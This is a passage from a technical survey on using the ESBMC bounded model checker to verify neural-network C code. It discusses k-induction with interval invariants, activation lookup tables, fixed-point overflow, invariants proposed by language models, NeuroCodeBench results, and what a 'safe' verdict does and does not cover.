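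2. After one pass, i is 1 and sum is between 0 and 4. Merging this with the first visit gives 0 to 1 for i and 0 to 4 for sum. Both upper ends have risen, so widening sets both to infinity.
3. In the next pass, the loop condition limits i to at most 2. The weight is then between −3 and 2, and the product between −6 and 4. The lower end of sum drops below 0, so widening sets it to minus infinity.

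After the loop, the analysis has no bounds on sum and can establish only that the output y ≥ 0. If the code writes out every multiplication instead, the analysis keeps sum between −6 and 6.

Even with written-out code, the tool loses this range if it does not do arithmetic on intervals. Menezes and colleagues switched interval arithmetic off for the 2024 software verification competition because it slowed the tool down on programs with very long loops. Without it, the interval for the result of any addition or multiplication has no limits. *Interval Analysis in Industrial-Scale BMC Software Verifiers* suggests that this makes little difference on ordinary programs. On a subset of competition tasks, ESBMC proved 1,991 programs safe without interval arithmetic and 1,992 with arithmetic and widening. Switching it off could affect network code much more, because that code consists almost entirely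 of additions and multiplications.

### Adding the intervals to the three checks

In their 2020 paper, Sena and colleagues insert the intervals into the program as `assume` statements. Let J(s) mean that every variable in state s lies within its interval. The three formulas become:

B′(k) = I(s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ J(s₁) ∧ … ∧ J(sₖ) ∧ (¬φ(s₁) ∨ … ∨ ¬φ(sₖ))

F′(k) = I(s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ J(s₁) ∧ … ∧ J(sₖ) ∧ ¬ψ(sₖ)

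S′(k) = J(sₙ) ∧ φ(sₙ) ∧ T′(sₙ, sₙ₊₁) ∧ … ∧ φ(sₙ₊ₖ₋₁) ∧ T′(sₙ₊ₖ₋₁, sₙ₊ₖ) ∧ ¬φ(sₙ₊ₖ)

The printed versions of B′ and F′ contain only one J term, whose index the formula does not define. The term presumably stands for all k states, as written here.

If J is true in every reachable state, B′(k) is satisfiable exactly when B(k) is, and F′(k) exactly when F(k) is. These formulas describe only executions from the start of the program, and J already holds throughout them, so the intervals can change the solving time but not the answer. S(k) allows executions to start in any state, so adding J can turn a failed proof into a successful one.

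### A gated counter

Suppose an endless loop updates two integers, g and h, both starting at 0:

g′ = g, h′ = h + g

The gate g determines whether h grows. The property h ≤ 10 holds because h stays at 0. The base case finds no violation, and the forward condition fails at every bound because the loop never ends.

The inductive condition also fails at every bound k. The solver can choose g = 1 and h = 11 − k as the starting values. Then h takes the values 11 − k, 12 − k, …, 10 in the first k states, which are all safe, and 11 in the next, which is unsafe. This works for every k if the integers are unbounded. With 32-bit integers it works up to a k of about two billion, which makes no practical difference.

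Interval analysis finds that g is always 0, since it starts at 0 and no pass changes it. With g = 0 as an assumption, S′(1) requires h ≤ 10 in the first state and h + 0 > 10 in the second, which is impossible, so the property is proved at k = 1. This proof needs only the interval for g, so it works even with interval arithmetic switched off, when the analysis finds no limits for h. If interval arithmetic were switched on, the analysis would also find that h is always 0, and induction would be unnecessary.

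The example assumes that the tool havocs g. Under the rule from the section on the inductive condition, the tool does this only if the loop body assigns to g, for instance by writing g's old value back.

Intervals cannot help when the missing fact relates several variables. For example, the earlier program that adds a constant `a` to a total `sn` needs the invariant `sn = (i − 1)·a`. In *Model Checking Embedded C Software using k-Induction and Invariants (extended version)* (2015), Rocha, Ismail and colleagues inferred such linear relations with PIPS, an external code-analysis tool. On 142 competition programs with loops, their tool DepthK scored 140 points, against 105 for ESBMC's k-induction without invariants. On 34 embedded programs, DepthK scored 34 points against ESBMC's 36, partly because generating the invariants sometimes failed.

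### Why an added assumption must be true

If a real execution contradicts an added assumption, all three checks ignore that execution. The base case can then miss a violation, and the forward condition can report that every loop has finished even though an ignored execution is still running.

The 2020 paper contains a small example of this mistake. Sena and colleagues replace the sigmoid with a table of stored values and convert the neuron's weighted sum u into a position in the table:

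index = 100·u + 2000

The function returns 0 if the index is negative and 1 if it is at least 4000, and otherwise reads the table. In the version with added invariants, the branch for index ≥ 4000 begins by assuming index ≥ 4001, when it should assume index ≥ 4000. The verifier therefore ignores any execution with an index of exactly 4000, which corresponds to u = 20. If the code rounds the index down to a whole number, the verifier ignores every u from 20 up to 20.01, and any image that gives some neuron such a sum. The mistake may be only in the printed listing, since ESBMC computes and inserts its intervals automatically.

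Overflow can make an interval false in the same way. In the earlier ⟨5,2⟩ example, where 15.75 + 0.25 wraps around to −16, an analysis that ignored the limits of the format would conclude that the result is 16. If the verifier assumed this, it would discard the only real execution. ESBMC also offers intervals that wrap around with the machine's numbers, but it solved fewer competition programs with them because they take longer to merge. *Interval Analysis in Industrial-Scale BMC Software Verifiers* warns that ESBMC can also produce false invariants for programs that call functions through pointers. Some network code uses such pointers to select its activation functions.

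As a safeguard, DepthK raises k by five after a proof and runs the base case again. This can expose a wrong proof if the error is only slightly deeper, but not if the false assumption is still in the program and excludes the execution that reaches the error.

### Replacing the sigmoid with a table

Reading a table takes a solver much less work than the sigmoid's exponential. The 2021 paper by Sena and colleagues shows how many samples such a table needs. Suppose the table covers an interval of length L with N evenly spaced samples, including both ends. The gap between neighbouring samples is L/(N − 1). If the function changes by at most λ per unit of input, replacing an input with a sample from the same gap changes the output by at most λL/(N − 1). To keep this error within ε, the table needs

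N ≥ 1 + Lλ/ε

The sigmoid is steepest at 0, where its slope is 0.25. For inputs from −20 to 20 and an error of at most 0.01, the formula gives

N ≥ 1 + 40 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 1001

Outside this range the function is almost flat, so one constant on each side is enough. Always choosing the nearest sample would halve the error, so 501 samples would be sufficient. The hyperbolic tangent has a maximum slope of 1 and would need 4,001 samples under the same conditions as the first calculation.

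Sena and colleagues recommend making ε much smaller than the step between neighbouring fixed-point numbers. In the format ⟨8,8⟩ that step is 1/256, or about 0.004, so ε = 0.01 is too coarse. An ε of 0.0004 would require 25,001 samples, and their own tests show that tables of this size are hard to use. They tested tables for inputs from −6 to 6 with steps of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. With steps of 0.1 and 0.01, ESBMC reached a verdict on all 156 properties. With a step of 0.001, which gives about 12,000 entries, it ran out of memory on 66 properties, including all 62 for which the 0.01 table had given a counterexample.

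For the sigmoid, the finest table would not have improved the worst-case error much either. The tables return exactly 1 for inputs above 6, but the sigmoid of 6 is about 0.9975, which leaves an error of about 0.0025. This equals the error bound for a step of 0.01, and a smaller step does not reduce it.

### From one activation to the whole network

The bound ε applies to a single activation, not to the network's output. The next layer multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results, so the errors can grow. For example, if ε = 0.01, a neuron with ten inputs and weights of size 5 could receive a sum that is off by 10 × 5 × 0.01 = 0.5. The next sigmoid reduces this error to at most 0.125, and its lookup table adds at most another 0.01. An error of that size can change which class scores highest.

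The table also changes the program under verification. Unless the deployed network uses the same table, the verifier can report false counterexamples or return a "safe" verdict that misses a real violation. One of the 75 vowel properties in the 2021 tests failed with the coarsest table and passed with the middle one. All the counterexamples from the middle table were also valid in MATLAB without a table, but replaying counterexamples cannot detect violations that the table hides.

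A harness can avoid hidden violations by giving each activation an arbitrary value and using `assume` to keep it within ε of the table entry. If ε also covers the rounding in the deployed function, every real execution satisfies the assumption, so a proof also holds for the deployed network. This method produces more false counterexamples, because the solver can choose each neuron's error independently.

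Another option is to verify an actual implementation of the exponential, such as MUSL's. Since version 7.4, ESBMC has included MUSL's code for the most common 32-bit functions and simpler approximations for the 64-bit versions. The floating-point standard does not prescribe the exact result of the exponential, so a different library on the target system may round differently.

### How much time the intervals save

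On ordinary C programs, intervals mainly help with proofs. *Interval Analysis in Industrial-Scale BMC Software Verifiers* reports that intervals raised the number of competition programs ESBMC proved safe from 2,611 to 2,789, while the number of violations it found fell from 1,657 to 1,654. Intervals made a larger difference on Intel's power-management firmware, which has about 190,000 lines of code. ESBMC timed out after three days without them but reached a verdict in eight hours when they were used.

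The results on network code are mixed. In 2020, Sena and colleagues timed four checks of how strongly a fixed set of 200 images exercises a network's neurons.

| Check | Without intervals | With intervals |
|---|---|---|
| SS-Cover | 1,282 s | 820 s |
| DS-Cover | 1,221 s | 869 s |
| SV-Cover | 1,709 s | 935 s |
| DV-Cover | 1,804 s | 979 s |

The average time for these checks fell by 40%, from about 25 minutes to 15. The paper claims a speed-up of one order of magnitude in its list of contributions, but the measured speed-up was a factor of about 1.7. On a much smaller network with variable inputs, the time fell by 4% to 12%.

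Intervals made little difference to the searches for adversarial images. Of the 21 searches, 17 finished both with and without intervals, and their times differed by less than half a percent. Two timed out either way, one finished only with intervals, and one finished only without them. This is probably because every pixel can vary in these searches, so the intervals are too wide to exclude much. Separate intervals also cannot express the limit on the distance from the original image, because that limit involves all the pixels together.

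The 2021 paper by Sena and colleagues compares ESBMC's interval analysis with that of Frama-C, an analysis tool for C. ESBMC's intervals again had almost no effect. Frama-C's intervals cut verification times by up to two orders of magnitude, but only for properties that were true. This makes sense because a proof has to rule out a violation for every input, whereas a search can stop at the first violation it finds.

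Sena and colleagues attribute the difference to ESBMC computing intervals only for integer variables, while Frama-C also handles floating-point ones. However, the 2020 paper describes ESBMC's analysis as covering both types, and the comparison used fixed-point versions of the networks, so the 2021 explanation may be incomplete. They used both tools' intervals together in their later experiments.

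### Invariants from language models

Large language models can propose invariants that interval analysis cannot express. *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the goal is to prove that x is never 700. The invariant x > 0 is true but does not rule out 700. A stronger invariant, that x always leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, proves the goal because 700 is divisible by 7.

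A model's proposal may be false, so Quokka uses it only in combination with a verifier, which answers two questions in parallel:

1. Does the proposed invariant hold in the original program?
2. Does the target property hold if the program assumes the invariant?

If both answers are yes, the property is proved. If the second answer is no, the property is false even if the invariant is wrong, because an assumption cannot create a violation. Otherwise, there is no verdict.

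Wei and colleagues tested nine models on 866 competition programs with loops, using the verifier UAutomizer. GPT-5.2 did best, proposing provable invariants for 710 programs. With a limit of 60 seconds, UAutomizer used GPT-5.2's proposals to solve 21 programs that it could not solve alone. With 500 seconds there was only one such program, so the invariants mostly saved time on these programs.

The form of an invariant matters as well. Pinto, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Invariants Are Equal*, give a loop that starts with x = 0 and y = 100, then adds 3 to x and subtracts 5 from y until y is 0 or less. The goal is to prove that x > y at the end. UAutomizer's own invariant lists 21 separate cases, but a language model condensed it to

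5x + 3y = 300

This invariant holds at the start, and each pass preserves it by adding 15 and subtracting 15. When the loop ends, y is at most 0, so x is at least 60 and therefore greater than y. The simplified invariant halved the verification time. Pinto and colleagues then trained small models on simplified invariants like this one, and a model with 14 billion parameters matched GPT-5.2 on total verification time.

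ESBMC can use such proposals to strengthen its inductive condition. According to Dantas and colleagues, it checks each proposal with a solver, then adds the valid ones to the induction hypothesis and returns the others to the model for correction. They also report that Lemur, which combines a language model with a verifier, solved 25 of 47 hard competition tasks, while ESBMC alone solved one.

These tests used general C programs rather than neural networks. In network code, such invariants would mainly help with controllers that run in an endless loop, where a proof may depend on how several stored values relate to each other.

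## What experiments have shown

From 2019 to 2021, one group of researchers applied ESBMC to a few small networks, mostly to search for adversarial images. In later tests, researchers ran several verifiers on hundreds of programs with known answers, so they could count wrong verdicts as well as missing ones. ESBMC now handles most single layers but few whole networks. For two competition seasons, a fault in its k-induction produced hundreds of false proofs.

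### Misread vowels, 2019 and 2020

The first studies searched for adversarial images near 5-by-5 pictures of vowels. The small training set had 100 noisy vowels and 100 pictures of other shapes. In 2019, Sena and colleagues ran 14 searches, which took 1 to 63 hours each and averaged 19. Their abstract reports 28 adversarial cases, so some searches presumably produced more than one image.

In a 2020 study, Sena and colleagues ran 21 searches on a network with layers of 10, 4 and 5 neurons. Eighteen finished with interval analysis, and one more finished only without it. The searches that finished took about 47 hours on average, though the times depended heavily on the starting vowel.

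| Starting vowel | Searches | Distance limit γ | Hours, with intervals | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.3 to 1.5 | 77 to 127 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 0.5 to 2.5 | 12 to 83 | 0 |
| O | 4 | 0.5 to 2.5 | 4 to 16 | 0 |
| U | 4 | 0.3 to 1.5 | 7 to 12 | 1 |

The distance limit, γ, had no consistent effect on search time. A wider limit lets in more adversarial images but also gives the solver more to search. As γ rose from 0.5 to 2.5, the time fell from 83 to 30 hours in one series of searches around an E, but rose from 4 to 16 hours around an O.

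All 19 finished searches found an adversarial image. The study therefore shows that the base case can find violations, but it includes no proof that any vowel is safe. Sena and colleagues concede that a network trained on only 200 images is probably easy to fool. For comparison, they cite DLV, a verifier that uses real arithmetic and found adversarial images for 12-layer networks in 20 minutes or less.

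### Neuron coverage

Both studies also measured how thoroughly a set of images exercises the network. Developers of safety-critical software use a test standard called modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests to show that each condition in the code can change a decision on its own. For networks, a neuron in one layer takes the place of the condition and a neuron in the next layer takes the place of the decision. Four criteria compare the neurons' weighted sums for two images:

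- Sign-sign cover: exactly one neuron in a layer changes sign, and so does a neuron in the next layer.
- Sign-value cover: exactly one neuron in a layer changes sign, and a neuron in the next layer keeps its sign but changes in size by a set ratio.
- Distance-sign cover: no neuron in a layer changes sign but their values shift by some minimum distance, and a neuron in the next layer changes sign.
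- Distance-value cover: the layer shifts in the same way, and a neuron in the next layer changes only in size.

Between a clean and a noisy picture of a U, one neuron in each of the three layers changes sign. In the last layer, the neuron's sum goes from −0.56 to 3.36. The three neurons form two covered pairs, which the paper counts as 3 of 14 neurons, or 21%. That total includes only five first-layer neurons, but the paper elsewhere gives ten, which would make the figure 3 of 19, or 16%.

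The assertion required the 200 training images to cover 80% of the neurons. ESBMC correctly reported that they covered less than that under all four criteria. Every input in this check is a fixed image, so running the network would give the same answer. The check therefore tests the tool's arithmetic and operational models, not its ability to search.

In a smaller experiment in 2020, ESBMC did have to search. It looked for an input that would raise coverage above 50% on the first section's network with two hidden neurons. It found one for sign-value cover, x = 4 and y = 1.3125, and proved that none existed in the permitted range for the other three criteria. Each check took less than 30 seconds.

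### What "safe" means in a format that is too small

The 2020 paper also compares ESBMC with Neurify, a verifier that does not model fixed-point arithmetic. Both tools checked ten properties of the digit network with two hidden layers of 24 neurons, all for one test image. Each property sets an upper limit on one output, such as n₁ ≤ −18.77. Neurify found all ten safe. ESBMC checked them in four fixed-point formats, two of which cannot represent most of the limits.

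| Format | Range | Limits that fit | Reported unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨2,2⟩ | −2 to 1.75 | 1 of 10 | 4 |
| ⟨4,4⟩ | −8 to 7.9375 | 2 of 10 | 5 |
| ⟨8,8⟩ | −128 to just under 128 | 10 of 10 | 4 |
| ⟨16,16⟩ | −32,768 to just under 32,768 | 10 of 10 | 4 |

ESBMC reported n₁ ≤ −18.77 as safe in ⟨2,2⟩, where the lowest representable number is −2. If the harness had compared the output with the real number −18.77, every output would have violated the property. The conversion must therefore have changed the limit.

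In quarters, −18.77 is about −75. Four bits can hold only 16 values, so wrap-around arithmetic adds a multiple of 16 to bring the limit into range, giving −75 + 80 = 5 quarters, or 1.25. The check then tests whether n₁ ≤ 1.25, which is true of 14 of the 16 values in the format. If the conversion instead cut the limit off at −2, the check would test whether n₁ equals −2. Either way, the verdict does not apply to the original property. The 2021 paper by Sena and colleagues warns against this, using ⟨2,2⟩ as its example of a format that would overflow constantly.

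The two larger formats give the same result for each of the ten properties. Four properties fail in both formats, although Neurify found them safe. Since the step in ⟨16,16⟩ is only 1/65,536, these four outputs probably lie very close to their limits.

### Quantized networks, 2021

The 2021 study checked robustness in 52 cases. In 27 of them, the network has seven hidden neurons and identifies three species of iris from four measurements. For each species, the researchers drew nine boxes of increasing size around a typical flower, from 1% to 50% of each measurement's range. The other 25 cases use the five vowels, with five box sizes each. The researchers checked every case with 8, 16 and 32 bits, for a total of 156 checks.

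| Network | Checks | Safe | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 81 | 72 | 9 |
| Vowels | 75 | 22 | 53 |

Unlike the earlier searches, these checks produced many proofs, and most took minutes instead of days. Much of the speed came from the choice of tools. The solver Yices was up to two orders of magnitude faster than Boolector, while Z3 failed to complete most runs. With expression simplification switched off, every check ran out of memory on a 128 GB machine.

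The study is weak evidence about the incremental method. Its listed command enables neither incremental bounded model checking nor k-induction, so ESBMC probably unrolled each program completely in a single round. The researchers tried incremental solving but left it off because it saved no time. Song and colleagues later packaged the method as a tool that offers both incremental checking and k-induction, but their evaluation summarises the same experiments.

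Very short words gave erratic verdicts. The iris network needs six bits for the sign and integer part, so a six-bit word has none left for the fraction, and inputs between 0 and 1 have to become 0 or 1. All 27 iris properties passed at this length, probably because whole boxes of different flowers collapsed into one or a few points. At seven bits, several failed. One box of size 20% around the species virginica was safe with six bits, unsafe with seven, and safe again from eight bits on.

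Sena and colleagues found that verdicts stabilized at about 12 bits for the iris network and 14 for the vowel network. In at least one exception, the largest box around the species setosa failed at every length from 8 to 31 bits but passed at 32. The researchers suggest that such properties lie on the boundary between safe and unsafe, where any small change in the arithmetic can reverse the verdict.

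The largest networks in the study come from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It has 45 networks, each with 300 hidden neurons in total, though Song and colleagues describe them as having 300 per layer. ESBMC proved one property for all 45 networks, as did Neurify. Marabou, an SMT-based verifier for networks over the real numbers, timed out on 13. ESBMC was faster than Neurify on 24 of the 45 when Neurify was limited to one thread.

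Two choices make this result look better than it is. The researchers picked the property because the other tools timed out on it least often. They also used the format ⟨28,4⟩, which can represent large numbers but rounds every weight to a multiple of 1/16. The proofs apply only to these coarsely rounded networks, not to the original floating-point ones.

### A benchmark with known answers

These early studies could replay a counterexample, but they had no independent way to check a "safe" verdict. Manino, Menezes and colleagues (2023) therefore built *NeuroCodeBench*, a set of 607 C programs with known correct verdicts, covering mathematical functions, activation functions and 32 neural networks. They gave six leading verifiers 900 seconds and 6 GB of memory for each program. All six produced many wrong verdicts relative to the number of correct ones, and about half of the inconclusive results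 were timeouts on the larger networks.

The benchmark contained mistakes. In two programs for a lunar lander, a constant was missing its exponent, so no input satisfied the `assume` statements and any assertion would have passed. Another program was labeled "safe" because its output converges to 1, but for some inputs the output never reaches 1. The team and other tool developers corrected these errors before the programs were used in the 2024 software verification competition, SV-COMP.

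The second version, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, has 912 programs.

| Category | Safe | Unsafe | How the team established the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical functions | 42 | 16 | trying every input |
| Activation functions | 44 | 13 | trying every input |
| Single layers | 43 | 43 | construction |
| Hopfield networks | 46 | 34 | construction |
| SAT ReLU networks | 48 | 48 | construction |
| Polynomial approximation | 48 | 48 | trying every input |
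| Lipschitz-bounded networks | 54 | 54 | construction |
| Probability density | 22 | 13 | replayed counterexamples |
| Reinforcement learning | 103 | 193 | replayed counterexamples |

A function of one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, so it can be tested on all of them. The polynomial networks also have a single input, so Manino and colleagues ran each network on every float from −2 to 3, found where its approximation error is largest, and set three error limits that it meets and three that it exceeds.

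The SAT ReLU networks encode logic puzzles. Each puzzle is a list of clauses, such as "x₁ is true or x₂ is false", and the question is whether any assignment satisfies all of them. Each clause has its own neuron. The neuron for the example clause computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁). This is 1 when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the only assignment that breaks the clause, and 0 otherwise. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so it is 1 only if every clause holds.

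The inputs are floats between 0 and 1, so the network has a second output to detect values strictly in between. It sums x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all inputs. Each term is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive otherwise (0.25 for x = 0.75). The program asserts that the first output never reaches 1 while the second is 0, so any violation is a solution to the puzzle. The team built unsafe programs by choosing a solution and generating clauses that it satisfies, and safe programs by starting with a contradiction and splitting its clauses into longer ones.

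Lipschitz-bounded networks are built so that the output cannot change by more than the input does. If every input is within 0.1 of a central point, every output is within 0.1 of the output at that point, so a version with a limit beyond that distance is safe. For the unsafe versions, the team tried ten million random inputs and set the limit below the highest output they found.

A Hopfield network restores a damaged pattern of plus and minus signs by feeding its output back into itself. In these networks, a higher input should never lower the output, so two runs on the most extreme inputs give the lowest and highest possible results. But half of the networks use SoftSign, which the first section showed is not strictly monotone in 32-bit arithmetic, so a limit set exactly at the lowest or highest result could be wrong by a rounding error.

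The last two categories come from VNN-COMP, a competition for verifiers that analyse networks over the real numbers. The team based the 206 unsafe answers on the replay described earlier, but had to accept the 125 safe answers without checking them. If a software verifier found a genuine violation caused by rounding in one of those 125 programs, the benchmark would count it as a mistake.

### Eight verifiers on 912 programs

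Manino and colleagues tested eight verifiers in the versions and settings that their developers had submitted to SV-COMP 2024. Each had 900 seconds of processor time, 15 GB of memory and four cores per program. The researchers all help develop ESBMC, but they ran it unchanged, like the other tools.

| Verifier | Correct | Wrong "unsafe" | Wrong "safe" | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
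| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAchecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

On average, a verifier gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and a wrong one on 3%. Two thirds of all the correct verdicts came from CBMC and ESBMC. ESBMC failed 750 times, 539 by running out of time and 211 by running out of memory. Other tools often stopped in the first few seconds because they did not support a function in the program. 2LS returned "unknown" on 894 programs.

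Across all tools, nearly all wrong verdicts came within seconds, while correct verdicts came throughout the 900 seconds.

CBMC's lead over ESBMC is partly an artefact of the scoring. Manino and colleagues checked only whether each verdict matched the known answer, so a verifier that reports a violation for the wrong reason still scores a point if the program is unsafe. On the mathematical and activation functions, CBMC reported 66 false violations and at most 29 true ones, because only 29 of those programs are unsafe. A tool that answered "unsafe" almost every time would score roughly the same.

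On networks that use only ReLU, CBMC's advantage is more convincing. It solved 100 of the 204 programs in the polynomial and Lipschitz categories without a mistake, while ESBMC solved 22.

| Category | Programs | ESBMC correct | CBMC correct (wrong) | Average correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 86 | 72 | 69 (7) | 42% |
| Activation functions | 57 | 27 | 23 (33) | 25% |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 25 | 22 (33) | 16% |
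| Lipschitz-bounded networks | 108 | 16 | 55 (0) | 9.8% |
| SAT ReLU networks | 96 | 16 | 41 (24) | 7.6% |
| Polynomial approximation | 96 | 6 | 45 (0) | 6.6% |
| Hopfield networks | 80 | 0 | 36 (24) | 5.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 296 | 0 | 80 (0) | 3% |
| Probability density | 35 | 0 | 0 (0) | 0% |

ESBMC solved 124 (62%) of the 201 programs that contain only a function or a layer, and 38 (5%) of the 711 programs that contain a whole network. The single layers in the benchmark are small, with 2 to 10 values.

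Supplying C source code for the mathematical functions removed most of CBMC's false reports but did not help ESBMC. ESBMC's correct verdicts fell from 162 to 147, and it reported three violations that do not exist. It already contains some of the same code, so the additions mainly gave it more code to verify.

### The size at which ESBMC stops

ESBMC can handle networks of up to a few hundred parameters, and its limit is lower for proving a property than for finding a violation. Of the 16 Lipschitz-bounded programs it solved, 10 have layers only four neurons wide, which means between 69 and 77 parameters by the paper's formula. All the wider programs it solved were unsafe.

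ESBMC reached a similar limit on the SAT ReLU networks. It solved all 12 programs with five logical variables, whose networks have 122 to 322 parameters, but only four with eight variables and none with more. The largest network in this category has about 170,000 parameters. On the polynomial networks, ESBMC solved the six simplest programs and timed out on the other 90.

ESBMC unsurprisingly solved none of the reinforcement-learning programs, since even the narrowest networks have two hidden layers of 64 neurons, with 4,096 weights between them. The best verifiers for networks over the real numbers can handle more than a million neurons, at least for some properties.

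On the SAT ReLU programs, ESBMC's memory use rose with the size of the network, then dropped sharply above about 6,000 parameters. Manino and colleagues attribute the drop to runs that reached the time limit during symbolic execution, which needs less memory than solving. If they are right, a faster solver alone would not help with these larger networks, because ESBMC never finished building the formula.

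The ACAS Xu networks checked in 2021 are much larger than anything ESBMC solved here. Those checks used fixed-point numbers, intervals from Frama-C and up to 128 GB of memory, with no time limit. ESBMC also took nearly the same time on all 45 networks, which suggests that simplification had left the solver little to search. The two results are therefore compatible, but the benchmark is the better guide to ordinary floating-point code.

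### A fault in k-induction

Manino and colleagues also ran the ESBMC version from each competition between 2018 and 2026 on the same 912 programs.

| Competition | Correct "safe" | Correct "unsafe" | Wrong "safe" | Wrong "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 83 | 27 | 10 | 73 |
| 2019 | 113 | 57 | 34 | 89 |
| 2020 | 114 | 52 | 34 | 89 |
| 2021 | 119 | 92 | 34 | 81 |
| 2022 | 350 | 71 | 234 | 81 |
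| 2023 | 345 | 91 | 210 | 85 |
| 2024 | 76 | 86 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 134 | 97 | 10 | 0 |
| 2026 | 59 | 55 | 0 | 0 |

The number of programs that ESBMC declared safe rose from 153 in 2021 to 584 in 2022, but 234 of those 584 contain a violation. A "safe" verdict was therefore right 60% of the time. Since 49% of the programs in the collection are safe, the verdict carried very little information.

ESBMC's developers traced the jump to an error in their implementation of k-induction but do not say what the error was. Either of two mistakes described in earlier sections, havocking the wrong variables or making separate checks share a state, would produce false proofs of this kind. The error went unnoticed until the first version of NeuroCodeBench exposed it in 2023, even though ESBMC had competed every year on thousands of other programs.

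The 2024 version gave no wrong verdicts, compared with 295 the year before. Its correct verdicts also fell, from 436 to 162. Almost all of the lost correct verdicts were "safe" verdicts, and many of those had probably been right only by luck.

Other verifiers improved at the same time, and their developers told Manino and colleagues informally that they had fixed many errors in response to the benchmark. Under the competition rules, developers can see the programs in advance, so some of these fixes may work only on programs like those in the benchmark. ESBMC's clean record in 2024 is stronger evidence, because 305 of the 912 programs first appeared in the benchmark's second version, after that release of ESBMC.

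The 2025 version solved 231 programs but wrongly declared 10 unsafe programs safe. The 2026 version gave no wrong verdicts, but it solved only 114 programs and timed out on the other 798. Manino and colleagues describe the long-term trend as "non-monotonic but constant improvements". This is fair for wrong verdicts, which fell from 83 in 2018 to none in 2026, but correct verdicts rose only from 110 to 114 over the same period.

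The 2026 competition was the first to include NeuroCodeBench 2.0. Some verifiers did better on it than before, but the overall change was smaller than in 2024.

The benchmark exposed the faulty induction, but it cannot be used to measure how well a correct version works on the programs that most need induction. None of its 912 programs requires a proof about a controller that runs forever. Its only recurrent networks are Hopfield networks, which run for one to four steps, so a verifier can unroll them completely.

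## What a "safe" verdict covers and what it leaves out

A "safe" verdict means that for every input the harness admits, the program satisfies every assertion that the verifier checked, as long as the arithmetic and the library functions behave the way the verifier models them. As before, H is the input region that the `assume` statements allow, and G is the output region that the assertion requires. If P(x) is the set of outputs that the modelled program can produce from the input x, the verdict means:

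for every x in H, every output in P(x) lies in G

P(x) usually contains a single output, but it contains several if the model leaves something unspecified, such as the result of a library function. Szász and colleagues similarly describe a deployed network by the set of outputs that have a nonzero probability on the system where it runs. The verdict applies to the deployed network if P(x) includes all of those outputs for every x in H.

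A "safe" verdict also depends on the verifier being free of errors, and ESBMC's k-induction was faulty. SV-COMP penalises verdicts that lack a valid proof and uses other verifiers to check the proofs, but Manino and colleagues point out that those verifiers can be wrong too.

### Properties that ask too little

The verdict applies only to inputs in H, which is often tiny. In the 2021 iris tests, a box whose sides are 10% of each measurement's range covers at most one ten-thousandth (0.1⁴) of the possible combinations of four measurements. The largest boxes, with sides of 50%, each cover at most a sixteenth.

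A robust network can also give wrong answers. For example, a network that assigns every input to the same class is perfectly robust. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) therefore reports the fraction of test inputs that a network classifies both correctly and robustly.

The assertion may contain a mistake. In the first version of NeuroCodeBench, a test of the sigmoid and a test of the hyperbolic tangent both had the inequality reversed. A simple safeguard is to break the network on purpose and confirm that the verifier reports a violation. In the running example, changing the weight −3 to 3 raises the largest output from 6 to 12, so the assertion y ≤ 6 should fail. If it still passes, the harness is not testing what its author intended.

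### Empty input regions

If no input satisfies the assumptions, H is empty and every assertion passes. Sena and colleagues (2019) explain that ESBMC treats a false `assume` as if the program looped forever at that point, so the user sees no error message.

The interval [0.749, 0.498] printed in the 2020 paper has this effect if someone copies it literally. A deliberately false assertion exposes the problem:

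```c
float x = nondet_float(), y = nondet_float();
assume(x >= 0.749f && x <= 0.498f);
assume(y >= 0.749f && y <= 0.498f);
float a = 2*x - 3*y, b = x + 4*y;
float f = (a > 0 ? a : 0) + (b > 0 ? b : 0);
assert(0);                    /* in place of assert(f >= 2.7f) */
```

`assert(0)` fails whenever an execution reaches it, so the verifier's "safe" verdict here shows that no execution does. If the user swaps the two limits, `assert(0)` fails as it should, and the counterexample gives one input from the region. In this corrected region, the original example's property f ≥ 2.7 is false even without rounding, because the network returns 2.49 over the real numbers at x = y = 0.498.

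The test needs a bound large enough to finish every loop. If the running example has only two copies of the loop body, the unwinding assumption discards all executions, and `assert(0)` at the end of the program would pass even though the input region is not empty.

A failing `assert(0)` proves only that at least one input satisfies the assumptions. To check that a particular input, such as a test-set image, is in the region, the user can add an `assume` that fixes the input to that image. `assert(0)` should still fail if the image is in the region.

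Two of NeuroCodeBench's lunar-lander programs had empty input regions. The benchmark labelled one "unsafe" and the other "safe". A correct verifier would have declared both safe because no input could violate the property, so comparing its verdicts with the labels would have exposed the mistake in the first program but not the second. Checking an always-false assertion in each program would have exposed both mistakes, because the verifier would still have declared the programs safe.

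### Disabled checks

Verifiers can also check for faults that the user has not written an assertion for, such as reading outside an array. In the 2020 paper, Sena and colleagues list out-of-bounds indexing and null pointers among the faults their method covers. However, the command for their experiments contains `--no-bounds-check`, `--no-pointer-check` and `--no-div-by-zero-check`, and the 2021 command contains the same three options. The "safe" verdicts in both papers therefore do not cover out-of-bounds indexing, null pointers or division by zero.

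If the loop condition in the running example were `i <= 3` instead of `i < 3`, the fourth pass would read `w[3]` and `x[3]`, which lie outside the arrays. A bounds check would report this, but without one the result depends on how the verifier models memory beyond the end of an array.

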